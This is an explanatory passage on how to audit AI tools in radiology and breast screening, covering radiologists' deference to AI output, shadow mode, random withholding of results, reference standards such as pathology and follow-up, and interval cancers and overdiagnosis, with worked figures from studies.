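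The mix of scans can also change how people read. In the worked example, 28% of the re-read scans show disease, compared with 10% in ordinary practice. The FDA calls the resulting distortion context bias. Readers who notice the many abnormal scans may start to report doubtful shadows they would normally dismiss, and every extra false positive among the agreed negatives counts 14 times. If readers got the agreed negatives as a separate batch instead, only about one scan in 86 would show disease, and they might stop looking carefully.

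Departments could avoid both problems by mixing re-reads into ordinary work. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes something similar for hospitals where AI reports normal X-rays without a radiologist. As a continuing check, radiologists would report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI had classified as normal. If these arrived unlabelled among other X-rays, readers would have no reason to expect more or less disease than usual. But if the worklist labelled them as audit cases, readers would know that the AI had classified them all as normal.

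## Readings made before or without the AI

A blinded re-read gives an estimate of what a radiologist would have reported without the AI. A hospital can avoid needing this estimate by recording some readings before the AI's result appears, or by not showing the result at all. These readings come from the patient's own radiologist, who has the usual history and earlier scans.

### Shadow mode and the enhanced detection rate

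Radiologists' reports are free of the AI's influence while it runs in shadow mode. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests using this phase to calculate an enhanced detection rate, which shows how many cases the AI could add to those that radiologists already find:

enhanced detection rate = cases that only the AI found / all confirmed cases

In the earlier example of 10,000 scans, with radiologists who make some mistakes, experts reviewing the disagreements from shadow mode would confirm 80 cases that only the AI found and 180 that only the radiologists found. Adding the roughly 725 agreed positives gives about 985 cases, so the enhanced detection rate is 80 / 985, or 8.1%. The AI's measured sensitivity is about 82%, close to its true 80%. With the same expert review in live use, and radiologists deferring to the AI as before, the measured sensitivity would be about 91%.

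The enhanced detection rate does not predict how much disease the hospital will detect after launch. In this example, radiologists who can see the output accept only 16 of the AI's 80 extra findings and drop 90 findings that they would have reported alone, so the hospital detects less disease than before. Shadow mode cannot show this in advance because radiologists don't see the AI's output and so cannot defer to it.

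*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Aberdeen. Two readers and, where necessary, an arbitration panel assessed mammograms from 10,889 women without seeing the AI's opinion. After the routine decision, staff released that opinion only for the 1,345 women whom the AI would have recalled and the readers had not. Reviewers recalled 55 of these women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine reading. The College's formula divides the 11 additional cancers by the total of 117, which gives an enhanced detection rate of 9.4%. The study reports a 10.4% increase because it divides by the 106 found by routine reading.

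In shadow mode, a hospital may be storing evidence of a missed cancer that nobody will look at for months. Releasing the AI's opinion late also eases this ethical problem. In Aberdeen, the women still benefited from the AI, and the extra reviews added 6% to the reading workload. But reviewers spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the flagged mammograms and may have dismissed some real cancers among the 1,290 women they did not recall.

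Shadow mode gives less information when nobody establishes the patients' diagnoses. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, ran a tool in shadow mode on 13,802 chest X-rays in Greater Manchester over two months. That was too short to learn which patients had cancer, so they assumed that 1% did. The 95.9% sensitivity they reported came from a separate group of 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer, all of whose original reports had described an abnormality that needed follow-up. This excluded the cancers that radiologists had overlooked, which are the ones an enhanced detection rate counts.

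Even a good result can go out of date when the AI's threshold changes. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran Google's mammography system silently at 12 London screening sites in 2023, with a threshold based on data from 2016 (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). After about two weeks, the AI was recalling 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The researchers raised the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. An enhanced detection rate from the first two weeks would have applied to a much more sensitive tool than the one they ended up with.

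Software updates can have similar effects. The Royal College describes an update to a tool that measures lung nodules. The old and new versions disagreed about the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured sizes differed enough to alter follow-up. De Vries and colleagues avoided part of this problem by pausing changes to the mammography machines during their study, which a hospital can't do indefinitely.

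A department could test each update by running the new version in shadow mode, with its output hidden, while the old one stays live. But radiologists would still see the old version's output, and the two versions probably share many mistakes, so the reports would be a biased reference for both. An unbiased test requires hiding both versions from radiologists for a while. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, cites work that found no formal guidance for such silent trials and wide variation in how researchers conduct and report them.

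### Locked first readings

Hospitals can keep using the AI if they lock the radiologist's first reading. The radiologist records an opinion, and the software locks it against edits before showing the AI's result. The radiologist can then give a different final answer before signing, and the hospital keeps both versions. Baltay and colleagues similarly recorded students' answers before and after AI help.

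Auditors can measure the deference rate directly if radiologists record their first opinions before seeing the AI's output. In the 10,000-scan example, the first opinions and the AI would differ on about 790 scans. Experts reviewing those scans would find 180 cases of disease that the radiologists had caught and the AI had missed, and about 445 false alarms that the radiologists had dismissed. The final reports would follow the AI in 90 of the 180 and 89 of the 445, so the deference rates would be 50% for missed disease and 20% for false alarms. An ordinary disagreement review, which starts from the final reports, would cover only about 553 scans and leave out all 179 copied errors.

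A German screening study came close to this design in daily work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, where radiologists could choose to use a viewer with a "safety net". If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, an alert marked the region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists saw the alert for 2,233 women and accepted it for 1,077 (48%), of whom 204 had cancer.

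The 873 other acceptances led to no cancer diagnosis, but not all of them were commission errors in the final decision, because a consensus conference reviewed suspicious mammograms and only 541 of the 1,077 women were recalled for further tests. To calculate a deference rate, an auditor would also need to know how many of the 1,156 women whose alerts the radiologists rejected had cancer.

The safety net records an independent first opinion only for possible false alarms. When the AI rated a mammogram very unlikely to show cancer, the viewer's worklist labelled it "normal" before the radiologist opened it. Radiologists read these mammograms in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for those with no label. Because the radiologist had already seen "normal", their first opinion can't show whether the AI caused an omission error, the type of error that most inflates the AI's measured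 sensitivity.

A lock that fully hides the AI's output until the radiologist has recorded a reading would also have to hide negative results and any change in the order of the worklist. AuntMinnieEurope reports that Pesapane's team suggests radiologists first read without the AI and explicitly document their impression, to make reading safer. But nobody appears to have used such a lock to monitor a deployed radiology tool.

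The main drawback is an extra step on every scan, which may change how radiologists read. If they expect to see the AI's answer soon, they may hurry the first look. They would then miss more findings at that stage, and when the AI missed the same ones, these would be recorded as two independent misses instead of deference to the AI. The AI would also get credit for pointing out findings that a careful first look would have caught. Other radiologists may stick to an opinion because they have put it on record. That would protect them from some of the AI's errors but also make them reject good corrections, and the measured deference rate would not apply to colleagues who read without locking in a first reading.

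### Hiding the AI on a random sample

Random withholding combines live use with a small, permanent shadow mode. The AI analyses every examination, but the software hides its output for a random sample of, say, 5%. The two groups of examinations then differ only by chance, apart from whether the radiologist could see the output.

The table shows how this separates a change in the AI from a change in the radiologists. It uses the earlier formula for apparent sensitivity, assuming that the radiologists make no mistakes of their own and accept no false alarms.

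| | True sensitivity | Deference rate for AI misses | Audit, AI visible | Audit, AI hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | 80% | 0.3 | 85.1% | 80.0% |
| **AI gets worse** | 70% | 0.3 | 76.9% | 70.0% |
| **Radiologists defer more** | 80% | 0.6 | 90.9% | 80.0% |
| **Both** | 70% | 0.6 | 85.4% | 70.0% |

In the last row, an ordinary audit would show almost no change from the starting point, while the hidden sample would show the full ten-point decline.

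When radiologists also make their own mistakes, the hidden sample no longer gives the true sensitivity, but it can still be used to measure their reliance on the AI. In the example with imperfect radiologists, they report disease in 3.0% of unflagged scans and confirm 58% of flags when the output is hidden, compared with 1.5% and 66% when it is visible. An auditor can calculate these differences without knowing any diagnoses, but still needs independent diagnoses to determine whether the AI's influence did more good than harm, as when the AI is hidden for whole months. If radiologists become less skilled at reading alone after years with the AI, the figures from the hidden sample will change even though the AI has not.

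Small samples limit what one hospital can learn. If it hides the AI's output on 5% of 10,000 scans, and 10% of scans show disease, it gets 500 scans, about 50 of them with disease. If the AI finds 40 of the 50, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 67% to 89%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 80% to 70%, the auditor would need roughly 290 diseased patients in each period. That requires 2,900 hidden scans, or 58,000 scans in total per period, which only a large network could supply.

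The screen must also make clear that the AI's output is hidden. Many triage tools show little or nothing when they find no abnormality, so a radiologist could mistake a withheld flag for a negative result. If a department hid negative results more often than flags, as it might because withholding a flag seems riskier, radiologists would soon learn that a hidden result was almost always negative. For example, if it hid 20% of negative results and 5% of flags, and the AI normally flagged 12.5% of scans, only about 3% of the hidden results would be flags.

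The idea has a longer history in software that predicts patients' risks. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulates alerts that advise doctors against ordering a laboratory test when the software can already predict the result. If doctors follow the advice, nobody learns whether the prediction was right. The simulated system therefore withholds some alerts at random and gives those cases extra weight. If it withholds 5% of alerts, each of those cases counts 20 times. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) discuss a related proposal to withhold risk scores for a set of patients so that developers can safely retrain the model on those patients' data. In radiology, reports on a sample of cases with the AI's output hidden could serve the same purpose.

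Two recent trials show that randomisation is feasible in imaging, though neither used it for monitoring. PRISM, an American trial, randomly assigns mammograms to a radiologist working alone or with AI. UC Davis Health (2025), which co-leads the trial, announced $16 million in funding, and FindATrial's *Screening mammograms with or without AI assistance for breast cancer detection* estimates enrolment at 400,000. According to Radiology Today, a radiologist will read every examination in both groups. The trial will compare cancer detection and recall rates. It could also measure how much radiologists defer to the AI if the AI analysed the unaided group's mammograms too and the researchers stored its results without showing them to the radiologists.

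The British trial LungIMPACT, reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026), randomised days instead of patients. The AI moved suspicious X-rays up the worklist on some days and not on others. The analysis covered 93,326 X-rays at five NHS trusts. But reporters could see the AI's marks in both groups, so the trial provides no readings made without the AI. Woznitza and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine what the reporters would have found on their own.

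The researchers kept the AI visible in both groups because they did not ask patients for individual consent. Notices explained how to opt out, and one person did. Consent is also the hardest question for randomly withholding the AI, since some patients would go without a tool that their hospital considers useful. In Aberdeen, the AI led to about one extra cancer diagnosis per 1,000 women. Hiding it on 5% of 10,000 mammograms would affect 500 women and, at that rate, lead to about 0.5 fewer cancer diagnoses on average.

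Withholding the AI's result is less risky if hospitals reveal it as soon as the radiologist signs the report and have someone check any flag that the report doesn't mention. The patient still gets the second opinion, but later. A day's delay is probably harmless for a slow-growing cancer, but even a short delay could matter for a brain haemorrhage, and withholding the result would be hard to justify there if good evidence showed that faster alerts helped patients. Such evidence is sometimes missing. In LungIMPACT, for example, prioritisation shortened the median time to a report from 47 to 34 hours but did not significantly change how soon patients had a CT scan or a lung cancer diagnosis.

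### One blinded reader in breast screening

Many European screening programmes already have two people read each mammogram. If only one of them sees the AI's result, every examination has a reading made without the AI's influence, with little extra work. The auditor can compare how often each reader agrees with the AI on the same images. Randomly choosing which reader works without the AI would prevent differences in skill from distorting the comparison.

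In the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, 152,970 women had mammograms read by one radiologist who used the AI viewer and another who did not see the AI's results. But the radiologists chose when to use the viewer, and they used it more for mammograms that the AI had labelled normal. Mammograms with that label made up 59.4% of examinations in the AI group and 53.3% in the control group, where neither radiologist used the viewer. The main analysis adjusts for this and compares the two groups of women, not the two readers of each mammogram.

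Their unadjusted counts show why random assignment matters. Among mammograms that the AI classified as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations in the AI group (13 per 100,000) and 25 in 107,164 in the control group (23 per 100,000). The "normal" label may have led radiologists to overlook cancers. But if it had made them less careful, they should have referred fewer of these mammograms to a consensus conference, and they referred about 5% in both groups. They also recalled slightly more of the women in the AI group. The women in the two groups may have had different risks of cancer, and with so few cancers, chance could also explain much of the gap.

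In other studies, both radiologists read without the AI. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists read mammograms from 15,356 women, with the AI as an independent third reader. Of the 115 cancers found, the AI alone detected 10 and missed 13 that the radiologists had detected. All three readings came before the consensus meeting, where radiologists could see the AI's results. An audit therefore has to use the individual readings as its reference, because the AI could have influenced the meeting's decision.

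Even if the AI's output is hidden from the second reader, it can still influence them if they can see the first reader's opinion. Second readers could see that opinion at four of the five British screening services whose records from 2015 and 2016 Kelly and colleagues studied. If the first reader copies an AI error, the second reader sees it as a colleague's judgement, which may be more persuasive than the AI's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from an AI as if it came from a person.

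The design also conflicts with a major reason for buying AI, which is to replace one of the readers. Kelly and colleagues estimate that using AI as the second reader would cut total reading time by 32%. A programme that made this change would lose its blinded reader but could keep two human readers for a random sample of women. Where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, as in the United States, a blinded reader is an additional expense.

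### Staggered rollouts

Hospitals rarely introduce a tool everywhere on the same day, so sites that don't have it yet can serve as a comparison for those that do, as in the rollout to eight sites described earlier. This costs almost nothing and doesn't delay the tool at any site. For an audit, the later sites would also need to run the AI in shadow mode, so that the auditor could compare its output with reports radiologists wrote without seeing it.

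The comparison is weaker than random withholding because sites differ in their patients, staff and equipment. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, a 2026 study of several sites and manufacturers, found differences that an auditor could easily mistake for differences between readers. Hospitals may also reorganise their work when they introduce the AI. Woznitza and colleagues describe a before-and-after evaluation in Scotland in which the average time to lung cancer treatment fell from 58 to 51 days, but the hospital had also added a radiologist, administrative support and a staff member to guide patients through the process. The comparison ends once the last site has the tool, so it can't detect later changes.

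### Separate roles for AI and radiologists

Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research would change the workflow itself. In a 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, they argue that AI and radiologists should have clearly separate roles, because radiologists tend either to disregard AI suggestions or to rely on them too much. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes three models that hospitals could combine:

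- In the AI-first model, the AI handles an early task, such as summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- In the doctor-first model, the radiologist starts the diagnosis, and the AI then helps with tasks such as writing the report and recommending follow-up.
- In the case allocation model, the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and they share the rest.

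Rajpurkar and Topol propose this to improve care, and they call for pilot programmes to test it. Its effect on auditing would depend on the version used. The doctor-first version could work like a locked first reading if the software saved the radiologist's findings before the AI began to write. The AI-first version would keep the AI's opinion about the image out of the radiologist's interpretation, although a summary that left out an earlier cancer could still mislead the radiologist. When radiologists handle cases alone, their reports provide a reference not influenced by the AI for auditing an AI running in shadow mode, but only for the kinds of cases they receive.

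When the AI handles a case alone, there is no radiologist's report to compare with its output. If it clears a mammogram that shows cancer, no audit will show a disagreement. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a large trial of this kind of allocation in which, as a safeguard, 31,301 women each had their examination assessed under two strategies. Under the AI strategy, software classified low-risk examinations as normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without AI. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the AI strategy spared radiologists from reading two thirds of the examinations and raised both cancer detection and recalls by about 15%.

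With the parallel readings, radiologists could still catch cancers in examinations the AI had cleared. A programme that adopted the AI strategy to save work would presumably stop paying for those readings. It could have radiologists read a random sample of the cleared examinations, but the sample would have to be very large. In the German study, radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 mammograms that the AI had labelled normal, or about one in 5,800. If the AI cleared 100,000 mammograms a year and radiologists read 5% of them, they would find fewer than one cancer a year on average.

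## Pathology, follow-up and patient outcomes

A cancer that the AI misses on a mammogram will often come to light even if no radiologist reads the image. For example, the woman notices a lump, a doctor takes a biopsy, and a pathologist finds cancer cells. An auditor who can link that diagnosis to the AI's earlier output can count the miss without anyone re-reading thousands of normal mammograms. The Royal College of Radiologists considers pathology results or final patient outcomes the ideal reference standard. But doctors decide whom to biopsy, scan again or treat partly on the basis of the radiologist's report, so an AI that influences the report can influence these sources too.

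### What each source can confirm

| Source | What it can confirm | Usual delay | Who is missing | AI tasks it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biopsy and surgery** | Whether the tissue contains disease | Days to months | Patients whose report gave no reason to take tissue | Breast and lung cancer |
| **Cancer registry** | Cancers that any hospital in the area diagnosed, including later ones | One to three years or more | People who moved away, and cancers that never caused symptoms | Cancer screening |
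| **Repeat or more sensitive imaging** | Whether a finding persists, grows or shows on a better scan | Hours to months | Patients who recovered or had a reassuring report | Fractures, lung nodules, brain haemorrhage |
| **Discharge diagnosis** | What the treating doctors concluded | Days to weeks | Patients who never entered hospital | Conditions that other tests also confirm |
| **Treatment records** | That doctors acted on a diagnosis | Hours to weeks | Untreated patients | Findings that treatment reveals directly, such as air escaping through a chest drain |
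| **Death records** | That a patient died, and the recorded cause | Months to years | Everyone who survived | Safety checks on a whole service |

Pathology works well for correcting commission errors in breast screening, because a suspicious report leads to more tests. In the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, 64.5% of biopsies in the AI group found cancer, compared with 59.2% in the control group, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Roughly a third of the AI group's biopsies therefore showed that a suspicion was wrong. Pavlou and colleagues point out that a biopsy can also miss a tumour if the needle samples the wrong spot. Omission errors are harder to correct, since a woman whose mammogram is reported as normal does not have a biopsy.

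Death records are little help in judging individual AI outputs, because most deaths have other causes and treatment often works even after a late diagnosis. They also do not yet show a benefit from AI-supported screening as a whole. *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* found no direct evidence that AI-supported mammography improves survival.

### Disease that surfaces and disease that heals

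Follow-up works well for breast cancer because most missed tumours keep growing until someone finds them. But a small lung clot may dissolve and a subtle fracture may heal, and if the patient recovers at home, the scan will remain recorded as normal.

The earlier formula for apparent sensitivity can include this difference. Radiologists who defer to the AI leave out a share *q* of the findings that it missed. If a share *s* of those copied misses later surface, only *q* × (1 − *s*) stay hidden from the auditor:

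apparent sensitivity = *Se* / (*Se* + (1 − *Se*)(1 − *q*(1 − *s*)))

Suppose a tool has a true sensitivity of 80% and the deference rate is one half. If no copied miss ever surfaces, the audit gives a sensitivity of 88.9%, the same as a comparison with reports. If half of the copied misses surface, it gives 84.2%, and if nine in ten do, 80.8%. Follow-up could therefore correct most of this overestimate in breast screening but very little of it for minor fractures.

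### Two reference standards in one audit

Differential verification occurs when patients get different reference standards depending on their test result. It biases an audit if the standards would classify the same patient differently.

Suppose a hospital runs an AI tool on 1,000 wrist X-rays, of which 100 show a subtle fracture. The AI flags 75 of the fractures and 45 of the other 900 wrists. Flagged patients get an MRI, which in this example is always right. The rest count as having a fracture only if they come back in pain, and 60% of the fractures heal without a return visit.

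| Reference standard | Fractures counted, AI flag | Fractures counted, no flag | AI's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MRI for everyone** | 75 | 25 | 75.0% |
| **MRI after a flag, follow-up for the rest** | 75 | 10 | 88.2% |
| **Follow-up for everyone, without treatment** | 30 | 10 | 75.0% |

The middle row is wrong because the 15 fractures that healed unrecorded were all ones the AI had missed. Follow-up alone overlooks far more fractures but gives the right sensitivity, as long as the same proportion heal unrecorded among those the AI found and those it missed. It would still understate the tool's positive predictive value, at 25% instead of 62.5%.

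Kohn and colleagues describe a study of 958 adults with elbow injuries, in which everyone who couldn't straighten the injured elbow had an X-ray. Of the 311 who could, 58 had an X-ray, and two of those had a fracture (3.4%). Among the 253 who had only follow-up, three turned out to have a problem (1.2%). Kohn and colleagues estimate that about six more fractures in that group healed without anyone recording them.

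Their second example is a study of an older type of scan for lung clots, which included 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results. Angiography, a more invasive test, found clots in five of the 55 who had it. None of the other 76 developed a clot during follow-up. That gives a negative predictive value of 96%, which the investigators correctly called an upper limit. If the 76 had clots as often as the 55, about seven more went undetected, and the true value was 91%. The gap could be smaller, since doctors may have chosen the more worrying patients for angiography.

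The bias can also make a test look less accurate than it was. If a disease becomes detectable only during follow-up, a test that was correctly negative when it was done counts as having missed it. Both kinds of error occur in breast screening.

### Counting interval cancers

An interval cancer is a cancer diagnosed between a screening round that found nothing and the next scheduled round. Programmes count them differently. Sweden's recent trial included cancers found within two years of the last scheduled screening. Norwegian researchers also count cancers that appear 6 to 24 months after a false alarm. British women attend every three years, so their interval cancers can be diagnosed up to three years after screening, a year longer than in the Swedish trial.

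The length of follow-up has a large effect on the result. *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region* (Vejborg, 2026) presents figures from Denmark's national quality database for the 2020–2023 screening round. Interval cancers from the first year after screening made up 12.4% of the combined total of those cancers and screen-detected cancers. The same calculation for the second year gave 20.6%. An audit that stopped after twelve months would miss more than 60% of the interval cancers from the two years.

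The British study by Kelly and colleagues shows what this does to an AI's sensitivity. They ran Google's system on old mammograms from 115,973 women and followed the women's records for 39 months. Their percentages and counts imply the following:

| Cancers counted | Total | Found by the AI | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detected at that screening** | 876 | about 800 | 91.3% |
| **Also interval cancers** | 1,212 | about 884 | 73% |
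| **Also cancers detected at the next round** | 2,001 | about 1,082 | 54.1% |

No radiologist had seen the AI's output, so it could not have biased the first row. The 91.3% is still too high, because it counts only cancers that radiologists found. The 54.1% is probably too low, because some of the later cancers did not exist yet when the women had their mammograms. It is also hard to interpret without a comparison, since the first human reader's sensitivity on the same long follow-up was only 43.7%.

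Longer follow-up also turns some false alarms into correct flags. Of the roughly 7,500 women the AI would have recalled, about 11% had a cancer that screening detected, but 14% had one by the end of follow-up. Pavlou and colleagues cite a similar pattern in studies of MRI for early multiple sclerosis, which overestimated sensitivity and underestimated specificity when follow-up was short.

Researchers need to wait even longer to confirm that a flag was a false alarm. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a Norwegian study, selected mammograms that two radiologists had read as negative but the AI had scored among the most suspicious 5%. It included only women who stayed free of cancer through two more screening rounds, up to six years later.

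Records of interval cancers are often incomplete. Kelly and colleagues found gaps in the databases of local screening services and had to add known cases until each service's interval cancer rate matched the one recorded for it in the national system. A hospital that used only its own database would undercount the AI's misses. Kelly and colleagues also excluded women who had no later screening and no cancer diagnosis, so their results may not apply to women who attend irregularly.

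Including interval cancers can change the conclusion about whether a software update improved an AI model. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared an older and a newer version of one product in the Norwegian programme. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. The update therefore improved the AI's detection of cancers that radiologists already found, but not of those they missed.

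### Visible in hindsight or grown later

An interval cancer counts as a miss by the AI only if an abnormality was visible on the screening mammogram. In the Swiss study *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists reviewed the screening mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. They judged that 37 cancers (31%) had potentially been missed and saw no abnormality in the other 82 cases.

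Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, used finer categories. Three radiologists in Bergen reviewed 46 interval cancers that had followed tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces thin slices. They put them into four groups:

- Eight were obvious and should have led to a recall.
- Ten showed subtle signs that would not necessarily have justified a recall.
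- Nine showed only non-specific signs.
- Nineteen showed nothing that warranted a recall.

Of the 19 in the last group, 17 were found in the second year after screening. Late interval cancers are therefore more likely to be new growth. An auditor who wants mostly missed cancers could look at the first year separately, although some cancers found in the second year will also have been missed at screening.

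These reviewers had the later scans and knew where the biopsy had found the cancer, so their figures are best read as an upper limit on what a careful radiologist could have reported at the time. Moshina and colleagues cite a systematic review in which estimates of the share of interval cancers that radiologists had missed ranged from 4% to 40%, depending on the method of review. A blinded re-read, with normal mammograms mixed in, would give a fairer estimate.

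The AI's marks also need checking, because it can give a mammogram a high score without locating the cancer. In Bergen, it gave 27 of the 46 mammograms a score of at least 8 out of 10, which would suggest that it detected 59% of the interval cancers. Its most suspicious mark overlapped the cancer in only 16 of the 46 (35%). In 10 of those 16 (22% of the total), the reviewers had also classed the cancer as obvious or subtly visible. In the British results, Google's system flagged 25% of interval cancers but marked the precise lesion in only 58.1% of those, or about one in seven of all interval cancers.

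A flag in the wrong place may still be informative. RSNA's *AI identifies interval breast cancer* describes a British study in which a model called Mirai scored 134,217 mammograms with no detected cancer, 524 of which preceded an interval cancer. Mirai estimates a woman's future risk from breast density and other features, so a high score can be right about the risk even when the mammogram contains no tumour. Such a score is useful for deciding who needs an earlier appointment, but it should not count as detection.

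Local audits will have few cases. At the rate in the Swedish trial's control group, a programme that screens 10,000 women can expect about 18 interval cancers over two years. If the Swiss proportion applies, five or six of them would have been visible.

### What the Swedish trial measured

The best evidence on interval cancers comes from MASAI, the trial reported by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. In the AI group, the software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and it marked suspicious areas for them. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results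 in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts:

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| **Cancers detected at screening** | 338 | 262 |
| **Interval cancers** | 82 | 93 |
| **Sensitivity** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Interval cancers per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers per woman, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more). The trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse. A trial would need more than half a million women in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction.

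This is a strong result for the combined system of software, radiologists and reading rules, but it does not measure the AI's own sensitivity. Some of the 338 cancers may be ones that the AI marked and the radiologist would otherwise have overlooked, or ones that the AI rated low-risk and the radiologist caught. The 82 interval cancers include any that the AI flagged and radiologists dismissed. An AI with mediocre sensitivity could still improve the combined result if it found cancers that the radiologists would miss.

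To judge the AI alone, the researchers would need its original score and marks for every woman, linked to the 420 cancers in the AI group, and would have to check whether the marks were in the right place. The control group offers a cleaner test because its radiologists never saw the AI's results. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says in Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team is running the same software on the control group's mammograms and reviewing which interval cancers were visible in retrospect. Even in that test, a correct flag will count as a false alarm if nobody found the cancer within two years.

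### Cancers that would never have caused harm

The fall in interval cancers seems too small to explain the full rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5%. The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so its total was 420, compared with 355 in the other group. Random assignment should have given the two groups nearly the same number of cancers, and chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference.

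Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused the woman symptoms. Detecting either kind raises sensitivity without preventing an interval cancer. If the AI group had the control group's total rate of cancer but still 82 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 77.0%. By this rough calculation, about half of the improvement comes from cancers that would not otherwise have been found within two years.

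Pathology cannot identify overdiagnosis, because an overdiagnosed cancer is real cancer under the microscope. This distorts an audit of the AI in the same way as the wrist fractures do. The auditor counts a true positive when the AI flags a harmless cancer and a biopsy confirms it, but counts a true negative when the AI misses one, because that cancer is never found.

The largest concern is ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Allegretto's sensitivity figures for this type imply that it accounts for 23 of the 76 additional cancers in the Swedish trial. Vejborg reports that the share of screen-detected cancers that were invasive fell from 84.9% to 79.6% after the Copenhagen region introduced AI. An editorial quoted in RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* warned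 that such additional detections might not reduce interval cancers or improve outcomes.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, is more favourable. It argues that the additional Swedish cancers suggest a real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That argument is weak on its own, since an overdiagnosed invasive cancer would look the same. The interval cancers are stronger evidence. The AI group had fewer large ones (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 compared with 59), although the researchers reported these differences only descriptively.

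If AI mostly finds cancers earlier, the control group should catch up in later screening rounds, provided both groups then get the same kind of screening. If a gap remains after several rounds, overdiagnosis is the likely reason. Lång's team plans to study the next round.

### How the AI can influence the outcome

In the German study, women whose alerts the radiologist accepted went on to a consensus conference and often to further tests. Women whose alerts the radiologist rejected had no such tests unless something else raised suspicion. The AI's alert and the radiologist's response therefore determined which women had prompt follow-up and which would learn of a cancer only if it became apparent later. An auditor who counted only biopsy results would know the outcomes of the first group and assume that the second was healthy.

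Discharge diagnoses are more vulnerable, because no pathologist checks them. In the earlier example of 10,000 scans, reports repeated 90 false alarms and left out 100 real findings. If the disease were pulmonary embolism, doctors would prescribe blood thinners to the 90 healthy patients, and the hospital would code them as having had a clot. The 100 missed patients would have no such code unless they returned. If none did, an audit based on discharge codes would give a sensitivity of 89.9% and a positive predictive value of 71.2%, the same inflated figures as the audit based on reports. The two audits would agree because the codes were based on the reports, so the agreement would not be independent confirmation.

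Expert review of the whole patient record has the same weakness. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of a blood test for heart failure in which two cardiologists made the diagnosis without knowing the blood result, but after seeing the chest X-ray. An enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of their diagnosis, mainly because they gave it so much weight. Reviewers who read a record containing an AI-influenced report could rely on that report in the same way, which would make the AI look more accurate than it is.

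Successful treatment causes the opposite error. Suppose an auditor accepts a clot as proven only if the patient has another within three months. The AI found 800 of 1,000 clots, and doctors treated those patients but not the 200 whose clots it missed. If 20% of untreated patients and 2% of treated ones have another clot, the auditor will count 16 events among the patients the AI flagged and 40 among those it missed. The AI's sensitivity would appear to be 29% (16 of 56) instead of 80%.

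The most direct remedy is to give a random sample of patients a more accurate test, regardless of the AI's output or the radiologist's report. This is reasonable for an extra wrist MRI but hard to justify for an invasive test, which is apparently why the older lung-scan study did not use angiography on everyone with a normal result.

### The Danish screening programme

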